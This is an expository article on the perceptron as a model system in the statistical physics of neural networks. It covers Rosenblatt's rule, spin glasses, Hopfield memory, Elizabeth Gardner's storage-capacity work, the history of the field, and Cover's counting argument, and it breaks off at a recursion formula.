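# The Perceptron as a Model Learning Machine in the Statistical Physics of Neural Networks

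## The perceptron, associative memory and spin glasses

A perceptron is a learning machine made of a single unit, which multiplies each input by an adjustable weight, adds the results, and outputs +1 if the sum is positive and −1 if it is negative. The psychologist Frank Rosenblatt introduced the name in the late 1950s for a larger device that he meant as a model of the brain. From the mid-1980s, physicists who had worked on disordered magnets used the single unit as a model system because they could calculate exactly what it can learn when it has very many inputs. They wanted to know how many random examples it can memorise, and how quickly it learns a rule from examples that follow it. Their methods came from the theory of magnets, by way of a model of memory that John Hopfield published in 1982.

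### A unit that divides space

Write the $N$ inputs as $\xi_1,\dots,\xi_N$ and the weights as $w_1,\dots,w_N$. In the notation of Lucibello and Malatesta (2025), in *Statistical Mechanics of Artificial Neural Networks*, a set of lecture notes, the output is

$$\hat y=\mathrm{sign}\left(\frac{1}{\sqrt N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} w_i\,\xi_i\right).$$

The factor $1/\sqrt N$ has no effect on the sign. It only keeps the sum at an ordinary size when $N$ is large.

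Each input is a point in a space of $N$ dimensions. The points where the weighted sum is zero form a hyperplane (a line if $N=2$, a plane if $N=3$) that passes through the origin at right angles to the weight vector. The unit outputs +1 on one side and −1 on the other, so learning means turning the hyperplane until each point is on its correct side. An extra input that always equals 1 allows the hyperplane to shift away from the origin, and the weight of that input acts as a threshold. A pattern is an input together with its correct label $y$, which is +1 or −1. The unit classifies a pattern correctly when $y$ times the weighted sum is positive.

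### Learning from errors

In *The Perceptron*, Rosenblatt (1958) described a machine with a retina of sensory units wired at random to a layer of association units, which drove the response units. Only the strength of the association units' signals changed with experience. In the simplest versions, an active unit grew stronger every time, whether or not the response was right. Rosenblatt also considered "bivalent" systems, in which reward and punishment could raise or lower an active unit's strength. The rule now named after him, which changes the weights only after a mistake, came slightly later. Novikoff (1963), in *On Convergence Proofs for Perceptrons*, credits it to Rosenblatt and cites a report of February 1960.

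The rule goes through the patterns one after another. If the unit classifies a pattern correctly, the weights stay the same. If it does not (a sum of exactly zero counts as a mistake), the rule changes the weight vector to $w+y\,\xi$, which adds the input to the weights if the label is +1 and subtracts it if the label is −1.

In a simple example, a perceptron has two inputs, each +1 or −1, and should output +1 only when both are +1. A third input is constant, so there are four possible patterns. The weights start at zero.

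| Step | Input | Label | Weighted sum | Weights afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | A = (+1, +1, 1) | +1 | 0 | (1, 1, 1) |
| 2 | B = (+1, −1, 1) | −1 | +1 | (0, 2, 0) |
| 3 | C = (−1, +1, 1) | −1 | +2 | (1, 1, −1) |
| 4 | D = (−1, −1, 1) | −1 | −3 | no change |
| 5 | A | +1 | +1 | no change |
| 6 | B | −1 | −1 | no change |
| 7 | C | −1 | −1 | no change |

Three corrections are enough, and the final weights give +1 exactly when the two inputs add up to more than 1. However, correcting B at step 2 increased the error in the sum for C from 1 to 2.

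By the perceptron convergence theorem, if some weight vector classifies all the patterns correctly and every pattern keeps recurring, the rule makes only a finite number of corrections and ends at weights that classify them all, whatever the starting weights. This was not obvious, and Novikoff recalls that early, cloudy versions of the theorem caused doubt among "reasonable men". The proof compares two bounds on the length of the weight vector. Every correction adds at least a fixed amount along the direction of the solution, so after $n$ corrections the squared length is at least of order $n^2$. But a correction happens only when the weights point away from the vector added, or at right angles to it, so the squared length grows at most in proportion to $n$. Both bounds can hold for only a finite number of corrections. From zero initial weights, that number is at most $M/d^2$, where $M$ is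 the largest squared length of an input and $d$ is the distance from a separating hyperplane to the nearest pattern. In the example, $M=3$ and the largest possible $d$ is $1/\sqrt3$, so the bound is nine corrections, while the run needed three.

All of this assumes that a solution exists, and the standard example without one is exclusive or (XOR) on the same four inputs. XOR asks for +1 when exactly one of the two inputs is +1. The sums for B and C must then be positive, and adding these two conditions gives $w_3>0$. But the sums for A and D must be negative, and adding those conditions gives $w_3<0$. In *Perceptrons*, Minsky and Papert (1969) proved similar limits for a larger machine, in which the final unit takes a weighted vote over many small detectors and each detector sees only a small patch of an image. Such a machine cannot tell whether a figure is connected. Their proof uses four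 figures that differ only at the left and right ends. Changing either end alone connects a disconnected figure, so it must raise the vote. No detector sees both ends, so changing both must raise the vote even more, yet the resulting figure is disconnected. The proof concerns what a weighted vote can express, not learning or probability. Minsky and Papert also knew that networks with more layers can compute XOR. One unit can detect whether at least one input is +1, a second can detect whether both are, and a third can subtract the second from the first.

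XOR was chosen as a task because it is hard. Rosenblatt had begun in 1958 to study how the unit fares on random tasks. In what he called an ideal environment, the experimenter shows the machine, say, a thousand random collections of lit points, and arbitrarily reinforces one response for the first five hundred and the other response for the rest. He compared this environment to the ideal gas of physics, a convenient artifact for analysis. He found that recall sinks towards chance as the number of stimuli grows, and that the machine can do no better than chance on new stimuli, since there is no rule to discover. The physicists of the 1980s also began with random inputs and arbitrary labels. By then they had a theory of systems that must satisfy many random constraints at once.

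### Three spins that cannot agree

The theory came from magnets. In the simplest model of a magnet each atom carries a spin $S_i$ that is either +1 or −1, and each pair of spins has a coupling $J_{ij}$. A positive (ferromagnetic) coupling favours equal spins and a negative (antiferromagnetic) one favours opposite spins. The energy is

$$E=-\sum_{i<j}J_{ij}S_iS_j,$$

so every satisfied coupling lowers it and every violated one raises it.

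A spin system is frustrated when no arrangement of its spins satisfies every coupling. This happens with three spins if $J_{12}=J_{13}=+1$ and $J_{23}=-1$, because spin 1 should equal both spin 2 and spin 3, but spins 2 and 3 should differ. Of the eight possible states, six satisfy two couplings and have energy −1, and the other two satisfy none and have energy +3. If all three couplings were positive, only two states, all up and all down, would have the lowest energy, −3. Even in this small system, frustration raises the number of lowest-energy states from two to six.

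A spin glass is a magnet with a huge number of spins whose couplings are randomly positive or negative, so frustrated triangles are everywhere. *Statistical Mechanics of Neural Networks* (Sompolinsky, 1988) explains that when the interactions are long-ranged, the energy has an enormous number of local minima, many of them very close to the lowest energy and surrounded by high barriers. As it cools, a spin glass usually gets stuck in one of these minima and does not reach equilibrium in any reasonable time.

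The couplings in such a magnet are random but stay fixed while the spins flip. This fixed randomness is called quenched disorder. When a perceptron learns random patterns, the patterns are the quenched disorder, and the changing weights play the role of the spins. Frustration appears too, as it did when the correction for B made C worse.

### Why the average misleads

Physicists cannot solve a system with quenched disorder sample by sample, so they let the system become infinitely large and look for quantities that have the same value in almost every sample. For the perceptron, the number of patterns $P$ and the number of weights $N$ both go to infinity while their ratio, the load $\alpha=P/N$, stays fixed. In that limit a few numbers, the order parameters, are enough to describe the whole system. The order parameter of an ordinary magnet is its magnetisation, the average of all its spins.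 For a perceptron, a natural order parameter is the overlap $q=\frac1N\sum_i w^a_i w^b_i$ between two weight vectors $w^a$ and $w^b$ of squared length $N$ that both solve the problem. The overlap is 1 if the vectors coincide and 0 if they are at right angles.

The central quantity, $Z$, is the fraction of all weight vectors that classify every pattern correctly. Only the direction of the weights matters, so the candidates can be treated as points on a sphere. The first pattern rules out half of the sphere, and each further pattern removes a random fraction of what is left. $Z$ is therefore a product of many random factors, and the average of such a product can be far from its typical value.

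Suppose a product has ten independent factors, each equal to 0.9 or 0.1 with equal probability. Each factor averages 0.5, so the product averages $0.5^{10}$, or about 0.00098. But a typical product has about five factors of each kind, and $0.9^5\times0.1^5$ is about 0.0000059, some 165 times smaller. The average is so much higher because of rare, large products. Only about one product in a hundred has at least nine factors of 0.9, but these account for nearly three quarters of the average. With a hundred factors, the average exceeds the typical value by a factor of about $10^{22}$, so it is useless for predicting the result of a single experiment.

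Taking logarithms solves this problem, because the logarithm of a product is a sum, and sums of many independent terms stay close to their averages. In the example, the logarithm of a factor averages −1.204, which is $\ln 0.3$, and $0.3^{10}$ is the typical value above. Physicists therefore average $\ln Z$ over the patterns instead of $Z$. They call the average of the logarithm "quenched" and the logarithm of the average "annealed". The annealed version is far easier to calculate, and Lucibello and Malatesta point out that it is still useful as an upper bound, since it is never below the quenched one.

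For a real perceptron the factors are not independent, and averaging the logarithm directly is very hard. The replica method replaces the logarithm by means of the identity

$$\langle\ln Z\rangle=\lim_{n\to0}\frac{\langle Z^n\rangle-1}{n},$$

in which $Z^n$, for whole numbers $n$, describes $n$ copies ("replicas") of the system that share the same disorder. One calculates the average for whole $n$, treats the resulting formula as valid for every $n$, and lets $n$ go to zero, a step that has no general mathematical justification.

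### Hopfield's memory

What brought these methods to neural networks was a model of associative memory, the ability to recover a whole item from a damaged or partial copy. William Little had pointed out the likeness between networks of neurons and magnets in 1974, and Hopfield (1982), in *Neural networks and physical systems with emergent collective computational abilities*, turned it into a working memory. His network consists of $N$ threshold units, each of which receives signals from all the others. Hopfield gave the units the values 0 and 1; with the values ±1 that physicists prefer, a unit picked at random adopts the state

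$$S_i=\mathrm{sign}\Big(\sum_{j\neq i}J_{ij}S_j\Big),$$

then another unit does the same, and so on. Every unit is a threshold device like the perceptron, but signals in a perceptron run forward only, while here each output returns as an input to the rest. Hopfield attributed all his interesting results to this strong feedback.

If the couplings are symmetric ($J_{ij}=J_{ji}$), no update can raise the magnetic energy written above, so the network settles into a local minimum and stays there. A memory is then a minimum at or near the stored pattern, and recall means starting from a nearby state and settling into that minimum.

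To put the minima in place, Hopfield used a storage rule based on an idea of the psychologist Donald Hebb, who proposed in 1949 that activity in a set of neurons changes their connections so as to reinforce that pattern of activity. For $P$ patterns $\xi^1,\dots,\xi^P$ of +1s and −1s the Hebb rule reads

$$J_{ij}=\frac1N\sum_{\mu=1}^{P}\xi_i^\mu\,\xi_j^\mu.$$

Each pattern makes a positive contribution to the coupling between two units that agree in it and a negative one if they differ. A single pattern satisfies every coupling, so there is no frustration, but adding patterns can introduce it. For example, storing (+,+,+), (+,+,−) and (+,−,+) in three units gives the frustrated triangle described earlier, up to a factor of 1/3. The three patterns and their mirror images are the six states that tie for the lowest energy. The network still does not work as a memory, because it can move from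 one pattern to another by flipping single units without changing its energy.

In a large network, stored patterns begin to interfere with each other more gradually. When the network is in one of its stored patterns, that pattern contributes a signal of strength 1 to each unit in the right direction, while the other patterns contribute noise with a variance of about $P/N$. Hopfield simulated networks of 30 and 100 units with random patterns. With 5 patterns in 100 units, the memories were almost always stable. With 15, about half drifted to a stable state with fewer than five wrong units, and the rest ended up in quite different states. He put the limit at about $0.15N$ patterns.

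Simulations of a hundred units are slender evidence for a law about large $N$, and there was a result that seemed to contradict it. Gérard Weisbuch and Edward Posner had each proved that the stored patterns are exactly stable only if $P$ is below $N/(2\ln N)$, which is a vanishing fraction of $N$ as the network grows. Amit, Gutfreund and Sompolinsky (1985), in *Storing Infinite Numbers of Patterns in a Spin-Glass Model of Neural Networks*, resolved the conflict with the replica method. They described the network by three order parameters: the overlap $m$ between its state and the pattern it is recalling, the degree to which the units have frozen, and a number $r$ that measures the random overlaps with all the other patterns. Without random noise in the updating, the equation for $m$ is

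$$m=\mathrm{erf}\left(\frac{m}{\sqrt{2\alpha r}}\right),$$

where erf is the error function of statistics and $r$ itself depends on $m$ and $\alpha$. For loads above 0.138 the only solution is $m=0$, and the network retains nothing. Just below 0.138 a solution with $m=0.967$ appears all at once. Recall there is imperfect, with about 1.5 per cent of the units wrong, and it improves very rapidly as the load falls. So both sides had been right. In a network of a million units, perfect recall is possible for about 36,000 patterns, and nearly perfect recall for about 138,000.

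Feedback makes the collapse sudden. At a load of 0.138, noise of variance 0.138 against a signal of 1 would by itself flip only about 0.4 per cent of the units. These errors disturb other units, and the effective noise variance $\alpha r$ settles about 50 per cent higher, with 1.5 per cent of the units wrong. At a slightly higher load the process no longer settles, and the overlap with the pattern falls to zero.

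Two details of the calculation matter for what physicists did next. First, the memories are the states of lowest energy only for loads below 0.051. Between 0.051 and 0.138, spin-glass states unrelated to any pattern have lower energy, but recall still works because the barriers around the memories grow in proportion to $N$. A theory that considered only the lowest energies would have missed most of the useful range. Second, Amit and colleagues assumed replica symmetry, which means roughly that all pairs of replicas are alike. At zero temperature this gave a slightly negative entropy, which is impossible for a quantity that counts states. The error was small at the capacity limit, −0.0014 per unit compared with −0.16 in the standard spin-glass model, and they expected a correct treatment to raise the limit only slightly above 0.138, if at all.

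The figure holds for couplings set by the Hebb rule, a formula that fixes every coupling in advance without correcting errors. The 1985 calculation does not show whether better-chosen couplings would let the same network store more.

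## How physicists came to use the perceptron as a model system

To find the best couplings for a memory network, physicists had to let the couplings vary freely and require only that every pattern be stable. This problem led them from Hopfield's network back to Rosenblatt's perceptron, a single unit.

### One memory network, N perceptrons

A pattern is stable if every unit keeps its state when it receives the signals of all the others. For unit $i$ and pattern $\mu$ this means

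$$\xi_i^\mu\sum_{j\neq i}J_{ij}\,\xi_j^\mu>0.$$

With $N$ units and $P$ patterns there are $NP$ such conditions. The conditions for unit 1 contain only $J_{12},J_{13},\dots,J_{1N}$, the couplings that bring signals into unit 1, and those for unit 2 contain only $J_{21},J_{23},\dots,J_{2N}$. Hopfield required $J_{12}=J_{21}$, so the two groups share an unknown. Without that requirement they share none, and one can solve the problem for each unit separately.

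For a single unit $i$, write $w_j$ for $J_{ij}$ and $y^\mu$ for $\xi_i^\mu$. The conditions become

$$y^\mu\sum_{j\neq i}w_j\,\xi_j^\mu>0\qquad(\mu=1,\dots,P),$$

and this is what a perceptron with $N-1$ inputs must satisfy to classify $P$ patterns. The best possible memory network is therefore a set of $N$ perceptrons, each of which works out the state of one unit from the states of the rest. If the patterns are random, a unit's state has nothing to do with the others, so the labels are arbitrary, as they were in Rosenblatt's "ideal environment". All $N$ perceptrons must succeed at once, but in a large network this hardly lowers the limit, because a little below it the chance that any one of them fails is already tiny.

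A network of five units can store the three patterns A = (+,+,+,+,+), B = (+,+,+,−,−) and C = (+,+,−,+,−). Unit 5 is + only when units 3 and 4 both are, so its task is the same as that of the two-input perceptron trained earlier, with units 1 and 2 as constant inputs. The Hebb rule gives it couplings proportional to −1, −1, 1 and 1. These produce the right sign in B and C, but in A they add up to zero, which leaves the unit's sign undetermined. Couplings of −½, −½, 1 and 1 give the correct signs, with sums of +1, −1 and −1 for A, B and C. Suitable couplings also exist for the other four units. Unit 1 is always +, so it needs only a positive coupling from unit 2. The coupling from unit 5 to unit 1 can then be zero, although the coupling from unit 1 to unit 5 is −½.

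The argument also applies to several perceptrons that receive the same inputs. Brunel, Hakim and Nadal (2025) point out in *From the perceptron to the cerebellum* that output units with no connections among themselves learn independently, so a theorist needs to study only one.

Giving up symmetry has a price. The proof that the network always runs downhill in energy no longer holds, and a network with unequal couplings can go round in a cycle for ever. Stable patterns stay stable, but that alone does not ensure that the network recovers a pattern from a damaged copy. Kinzel, in *Physics of Neural Networks*, an overview for European physicists that appeared in 1990, measures the size of the region from which a pattern attracts the network by its stability,

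$$\Delta_i^\mu=\frac{\xi_i^\mu\sum_j J_{ij}\,\xi_j^\mu}{\sqrt{\sum_j J_{ij}^2}}.$$

The larger this number, the more wrong signals unit $i$ can tolerate. It depends only on the couplings into that unit, so the problem still reduces to perceptrons. Kinzel also compared the two storage limits. The Hebb rule can store about $0.14N$ random patterns, while Elizabeth Gardner calculated that the best couplings can store $2N$.

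### What makes a good model system

Physicists study a model system mainly to learn about a large class of systems. The standard example is the Ising model, a grid of spins that point up or down and have lower energy when neighbours agree. It leaves out nearly everything about a real magnet. Quanta Magazine's *The Strange Physics That Gave Birth to AI* compares using it for real materials to planning surgery with a stick figure, but adds that it often works. Part of the reason is that most details stop mattering close to the temperature at which a magnet loses its magnetisation. *Statistical Physics, Neural Networks, Brain Studies* (Toulouse, 1999) explains that the exponents describing this change depend on the dimension of space and the kind of symmetry that the ordered state breaks. A simplified model with the same dimension and symmetry as the real magnet therefore gives the right exponents.

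The Ising model is also easy to alter. In 1975 David Sherrington and Scott Kirkpatrick turned it into a model of a spin glass by making the couplings random and letting every spin interact with every other. Hopfield set the couplings by the Hebb rule so that the model could act as a memory.

The perceptron also appealed to physicists because the methods of spin-glass theory could solve it when it has very many inputs. Kinzel described the approach as using a limited number of essential mechanisms in simple models that can be solved exactly. He wrote that the exact methods for learning could so far handle only a single layer of weights. So physicists chose the perceptron partly for its simplicity and partly because it was about as complicated a learning machine as they could then solve.

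The perceptron also has a sharp transition. In a large system with random patterns, the last solutions vanish at a definite load $\alpha_c$. Physicists had long studied such transitions in magnets and fluids, and they found that learning slows near $\alpha_c$, as magnets also slow near their transitions. Kinzel reports a calculation by Manfred Opper in which the average learning time grows as $(\alpha_c-\alpha)^{-2}$, so halving the distance to the limit quadruples the time.

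Predictions about the perceptron were easier to check than predictions about spin glasses. A large spin glass gets stuck as it cools, so its lowest-energy states are hard to find, whereas Rosenblatt's rule always finds a solution if one exists. In 1987 Werner Krauth and Marc Mézard published a version of the rule that finds the most stable solution, and in 1989 Joachim Anlauf and Michael Biehl published a much faster one, the AdaTron. With these algorithms, a theorist could predict what the best weights achieve and then compute those weights to check the prediction.

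The perceptron is also easy to vary. A theorist can restrict the weights to ±1, forbid negative weights, correlate the patterns, or replace the arbitrary labels with labels generated by a rule. Each variation requires only a modest change to the calculation, though some change the answer a great deal. According to Toulouse, some neural network models also strengthened spin-glass theory, because they turned out to be ideal testing grounds for replica symmetry breaking, the refined form of the replica method that Giorgio Parisi had invented for spin glasses.

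Physicists can use the theory of exponents to determine in advance which details of a magnet they may ignore. They had no comparable theory for the perceptron, so Kinzel argued from examples. He noted that the properties of an associative memory change only gradually when its weights are bounded or restricted to two values. This is evidence of robustness to those two changes, but it does not show whether a real nerve cell or a network with many layers resembles the model in the ways that matter.

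### The physicists arrive

Physicists took up the perceptron as they moved away from symmetric couplings, although symmetry had first attracted them to neural networks. In *Historical Sociology of Neural Network Research*, a thesis based partly on interviews from 1989, Olazaran (1991) quotes Hopfield's explanation that once he made the feedback symmetric, "its mathematics turned out to be the mathematics of the spin glass". Hopfield also thought that his name had helped, since physicists would take seriously a paper of his that they might not have read from somebody else. Olazaran found some support for this in a report that Robert Hummel and Steven Zucker had circulated in 1981. It showed that an energy function governs symmetric networks, but it attracted much less notice than Hopfield's paper.

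Hopfield's paper was also well timed. *Moving boundaries* (2024), an appreciation of Hopfield, points out that it came just after Parisi's solution of the mean-field spin glass, so theorists had new tools and neural networks gave them many problems to work on. The cognitive scientist Paul Smolensky was less flattering, telling Olazaran that physicists are "always on the lookout for new places to apply their tools". Alessandro Treves, then a doctoral student in Jerusalem, recalls in *Reflections on Simplicity and Complexity in Computational Neuroscience* (Rajan, Treves and Gaudenzi, 2024) that specialists in the replica method had begun to wonder whether it led anywhere beyond endless variants of abstract models. The brain gave their work a new meaning, he says, and he calls the result "mass psychotherapy".

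It is uncertain how many physicists entered the field. The engineer Robert Hecht-Nielsen, whom Olazaran quotes, estimated in 1990 that Hopfield and his early converts had brought in about a third of the people in neural computing by the beginning of 1986. Yann LeCun, then a doctoral student in Paris, writes in his memoir that only physicists cared about neural networks at the time, in a passage reproduced by Loureiro (2025) in *A Statistical Physics Perspective on the Theory of Machine Learning*. He adds that a physics symposium at Les Houches in February 1985, where he gave his first talk in English, changed his professional life. His claim that only physicists cared cannot be true of the whole field, since psychologists and computer scientists in the United States were building the Boltzmann machine, a network that learns with random noise, in the same year, but it may well be a fair description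 of France.

The physics school at Les Houches had already held a summer school on disorder in 1978, on what the organisers called ill-condensed matter. Gérard Toulouse, who co-directed it, had introduced the idea of frustration in 1977, and he did much to make Paris a centre of the new work. According to *La vie et l'œuvre de Gérard Toulouse* (Derrida, Mézard and colleagues, 2025), he moved to the École normale supérieure (ENS) in 1976 and spent 1985–86 at the ESPCI, a Paris engineering school. In 1986 he published a paper on learning by selection with the neurobiologist Jean-Pierre Changeux and Stanislas Dehaene, and another on a biologically constrained learning rule with the ESPCI researchers Léon Personnaz, Isabelle Guyon and Gérard Dreyfus. Krauth and Mézard worked nearby, and Guyon, who later helped invent support vector machines, noticed their algorithm.

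After solving Hopfield's model, Daniel Amit, Hanoch Gutfreund and Haim Sompolinsky held a year-long workshop on physics and the brain in Jerusalem in 1987–88. Toulouse spent that year at the Hebrew University's Institute for Advanced Studies. Treves describes the workshop as a crash course in neuroscience for passionate but ignorant physicists, who put every question about the brain in terms of Ising models because that was the one language most of them shared. He remembers that the spin-glass theorists came mainly from Europe, while the North Americans at the final conference were mostly not physicists and built more realistic models, which he then saw as technical work without much ambition. This is one student's memory after 36 years, and Hopfield, a North American physicist, was an exception to the pattern.

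In Germany, Kinzel led a group in Giessen funded by government and industry, where Opper, Anlauf and Biehl did the work on learning times and fast algorithms. Bernard Derrida, at the nuclear research centre in Saclay near Paris, was the link with Edinburgh through his collaboration with Gardner.

Toulouse later dated the heyday of the subject to "circa 1984–1988". He wrote in 1999 that he and his colleagues, emboldened by their success with disordered systems, had exercised a "right of pursuit" and entered neurobiology without quite intending to. He enjoyed the adventure but also felt the danger of "scientific tourism", meaning that a visitor to a foreign discipline has trouble seeing which issues are deep and which trends will last. For the following ten years he considered it a duty to teach younger physicists that kind of judgement.

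Several participants tell their stories at greater length in interviews recorded and transcribed for a history project on replica symmetry breaking, which is listed in CAPHÉS's *L'Histoire de la brisure des répliques en physique*, an archive page of the ENS. The interviewees include Derrida, Mézard, Sompolinsky, Gutfreund, Hopfield, and Ian Aitchison, who supervised Gardner at Oxford.

### Elizabeth Gardner

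Gardner made the perceptron central to this work by letting the weights vary instead of the units' states, so that learning became a problem in statistical mechanics.

Elizabeth Gardner's parents were both chemical engineers, and she was interested in science from an early age. She studied mathematical physics at Edinburgh and then gauge theory, a branch of particle physics, at Oxford, where she met the requirements for a doctorate but never formally took the degree. She began to work on disordered systems during two years at Saclay. In 1984 she returned to Edinburgh, where her position was precarious for some time, according to the Higgs Centre's *International Women's Day 2022* (2022). The British research council SERC paid her for two years to work on particle physics, then turned down her application for a further fellowship. The university gave her a fellowship of its own, and in 1987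 SERC awarded her a five-year fellowship on her second attempt.

Gardner was diagnosed with cancer in 1986 and bore the illness quietly. In 1985 she had studied spin glasses in which the spins interact in groups larger than two, and found the phase transition now called the Gardner transition. With Derrida she solved a generalised version of the random energy model, a simplified spin glass, and in 1987 she, Derrida and Annette Zippelius solved a memory network with sparse, asymmetric couplings. Her two papers on optimal storage appeared in January 1988. She wrote the first alone and the second, which allows errors, with Derrida. He remembers her as shy and friendly, and "quick to understand and to push very difficult calculations".

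In 1988 the university interviewed Gardner for a lectureship and assured her of a permanent post after her fellowship. She died three weeks later, on 18 June, at the age of 30. Parisi had his solution for spin glasses by about 1980, before Gardner entered the field, so it did not build on her work, although the Higgs Centre presents that work as a foundation for his 2021 Nobel Prize. He did take up the Gardner transition later, in his work on glasses.

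*Journal of Physics A* published a special issue in memory of Elizabeth Gardner in 1989. *Elizabeth Jane Gardner* (1989), an obituary by Derrida, Aitchison and Wallace, appears directly before an article in which Toulouse asked what neural network models had to offer neurobiology.

### Objections from biologists and engineers

At the end of the 1980s, Sompolinsky reviewed Hopfield's model and the work that followed it. Even he, a leading physicist, judged that its "impact on neuroscience is marginal", as quoted in *Emergence* (2025).

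Many biologists rejected the models outright. Toulouse compares their reaction to an earlier quarrel over polymers, the long chain molecules of plastics and rubber. Physicists had shown that very long chains follow general laws, and many chemists replied that these laws were irrelevant because the real interest lay in the chemical differences between polymers. The comparison explains the biologists' attitude well but is weaker as an argument against it, because physicists had reasons to expect that certain quantities would not depend on a long chain's chemistry, and they had no such argument for nerve cells. Kanaka Rajan, a physicist who became a neuroscientist, makes the biologists' case in her 2024 interview with Treves, saying that the details a physicist would discard as noise often account for most of what a brain does.

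Researchers who had studied neural networks before 1982 had a different complaint, that the physicists did not give earlier work enough credit. Hopfield told Olazaran that neural biology had had no theorists, relatively speaking. Olazaran remarks that David Willshaw and Christoph von der Malsburg, who had worked on such theory through the 1970s, would surely disagree. Associative memories went back to the 1950s. The physicists sometimes acknowledged these debts. Kinzel, for example, took the storage formula from a book by Teuvo Kohonen, one of the earlier researchers. The physicists contributed the exact treatment of large random systems, which the older work lacked.

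The physicists answered the biologists in two ways. First, they defended simplification. They argued that a model with only a few essential features can show that a property such as recall from partial information arises from the cooperation of many units, whatever else those units do. This is a good argument that such a mechanism is possible, but it does not show whether the brain uses it. Second, they set out to learn some biology, which was the purpose of the Jerusalem workshop.

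Engineers wanted machines that worked, and in 1986 Bell Laboratories built a chip based on Hopfield's model. It had 22 units and room for four short names, and Hopfield told Olazaran that nobody ever used it because it was too small. The networks that learned to read text aloud or play backgammon in those years had several layers, and their designers trained them by back-propagation, which adjusts all layers together to reduce the error. Kinzel praised such applications, but they came from simulations, and his exact methods did not cover them. He hoped to extend the AdaTron to several layers but had not yet done so.

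Some engineers accepted the physics but dropped the comparison with the brain. In a later interview, engineers at ESPCI credited statistical physics with much of the real progress in machine learning in the 1980s. They saw neural networks as efficient tools for nonlinear modelling, which need not imitate nature any more than aircraft do.

### After the heyday

Toulouse's dates fit the rush into memory and brain theory better than they fit work on the perceptron. Gardner's two papers came out in the last year of Toulouse's five-year period, and most of what physicists learned about perceptrons came later, as did the textbooks. John Hertz, Anders Krogh and Richard Palmer published *Introduction to the Theory of Neural Computation* in 1991, and Olazaran, who finished his thesis that year, was already using it to explain the Ising model to sociologists. In 1993 Timothy Watkin, Albrecht Rau and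 Michael Biehl reviewed "The statistical mechanics of learning a rule" in *Reviews of Modern Physics*. By then the focus had moved from storing random patterns to learning from a teacher. Andreas Engel and Christian Van den Broeck's *Statistical Mechanics of Learning*, which develops most of the theory on the perceptron before turning to multilayer networks, appeared in 2001.

The evidence that the field lost momentum in the 1990s is thin and comes mainly from retrospective accounts. In *Phase Transitions of Neural Networks*, a 1997 review, Kinzel looked back on about fifteen years of interdisciplinary research and declared that the statistical physics of neural networks would definitely survive over the next century. By 1999, Toulouse was writing of the heyday in the past tense, although he added that a lot of activity had followed it. *Modern applications of machine learning in quantum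 sciences* (2022) dates a "rekindled" interest in the approach to the 2010s and the success of deep learning, which implies that interest had faded. These sources don't establish how far it faded or when, and a count of papers per year would be better evidence than recollections.

Some of what physics lost moved into neuroscience. Toulouse used the perceptron as his standard learning machine in early work on neural coding and information, topics that Brunel and colleagues now count as important parts of computational neuroscience. *Emergence* describes the Hopfield model as a slow route into neuroscience for many physicists. Treves concedes that the movement's main effect was sociological, because it gave people trained in physics access to neuroscience and introduced neuroscientists to physicists' way of thinking. He does not fully accept the common view that it produced little concrete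 progress.

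## Storage capacity as a count of separable labellings

Thomas Cover derived the limit of $2N$ random patterns by counting, more than twenty years before Gardner calculated it. His result appears in *Classification and Generalization Capabilities of Linear Threshold Units* (1964), a report for the US Air Force, but physicists usually cite his 1965 paper, *Geometrical and Statistical Properties of Systems of Linear Inequalities*. The argument is elementary and holds exactly for a perceptron of any size, so it is the easiest way to see what storage capacity is.

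### Four quantities that go by similar names

A labelling assigns +1 or −1 to each of $P$ patterns, so there are $2^P$ labellings. A labelling is separable if at least one weight vector classifies all the patterns correctly. The storage capacity $\alpha_c$ is the largest load at which a random labelling of random patterns is almost certain to be separable when $N$ is very large. A small perceptron has no sharp limit, so theorists usually define its capacity as the largest $P$ for which at least half of the labellings are separable, as *Computational models of learning and synaptic plasticity* (2024) does.

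This capacity is a property of the machine and does not depend on how it is trained. Krauth and Mézard (1989), in *Storage capacity of memory networks with binary couplings*, contrast it with the capacities of particular rules, which are about 0.14 for the Hebb rule and about 0.1 if one keeps only the signs of the Hebb couplings. Better weights exist in both cases, but these rules do not find them. Rosenblatt's rule finds a solution whenever one exists, so its capacity equals that of the machine if it runs long enough.

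Computer scientists more often use the Vapnik–Chervonenkis (VC) dimension, named after the mathematicians Vladimir Vapnik and Alexey Chervonenkis. It is the largest number of points that one can place so that *every* labelling of them is separable. For a perceptron without a threshold it equals $N$. If $N$ patterns are linearly independent, one can solve for weights that produce any $N$ sums one likes, so every labelling is separable. But any $N+1$ patterns satisfy some linear relation

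$$c_1\xi^1+c_2\xi^2+\dots+c_{N+1}\xi^{N+1}=0$$

in which at least one coefficient is not zero. Suppose each pattern with a nonzero coefficient gets the sign of that coefficient as its label. Weights that classified them all correctly would make every nonzero term $c_\mu\,(w\cdot\xi^\mu)$ positive, yet the terms must add up to zero. At least one labelling therefore fails, wherever the points lie.

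For the four XOR inputs A to D, the relation is $A-B-C+D=0$, and the labelling that fails is XOR with the signs reversed.

The VC dimension corresponds to a load of 1 and the storage capacity to a load of 2. Between the two, some labellings are impossible, but in a large perceptron a random labelling is very unlikely to be one of them. The VC dimension requires only one favourable set of points, whereas the capacity applies to almost every set (Häberle and Bölcskei, 2026, *Function-Counting Theory for Low-Dimensional Data Structures*). Guarantees on generalisation often use the VC dimension because they have to cover the worst case. For learning machines in general, the capacity is at most twice the VC dimension per weight (Korutcheva and Tonchev, *Finite Size Scaling of Perceptron*), and the perceptron reaches this bound.

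Papers define capacity in different ways. *Memory Capacity of Neural Networks with Threshold and ReLU Activations* (2020) uses "memory capacity" for a number that cannot exceed the VC dimension, so for a perceptron it is not Cover's $2N$. The number of bits stored is a third quantity. A label carries a full bit only if +1 and −1 are equally likely, and a perceptron whose labels are nearly all −1 can store more patterns but fewer bits.

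### Cutting up the space of weights

Cover's count requires the patterns to be in general position, which means that every $N$ of them are linearly independent. Patterns drawn from a Gaussian distribution satisfy this with probability one.

Each pattern defines a plane through the origin in the space of weight vectors, consisting of the vectors for which that pattern's weighted sum is zero. The perceptron labels the pattern +1 for weight vectors on one side of the plane and −1 for those on the other. The planes of $P$ patterns divide the space into wedge-shaped regions. Two weight vectors produce the same labelling exactly when they lie in the same region, so the number of separable labellings, $C(P,N)$, equals the number of regions.

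A new pattern adds a new plane, which passes through some of the regions and misses the others. If it misses a region, the labels of the old patterns already determine the label of the new one. If it passes through, it splits the region in two, and the new pattern can have either label. The new plane is itself a space of $N-1$ dimensions, and the old planes cut it into $C(P,N-1)$ pieces, one for each region that it splits. This gives the recursion

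$$C(P+1,N)=C(P,N)+C(P,N-1).$$

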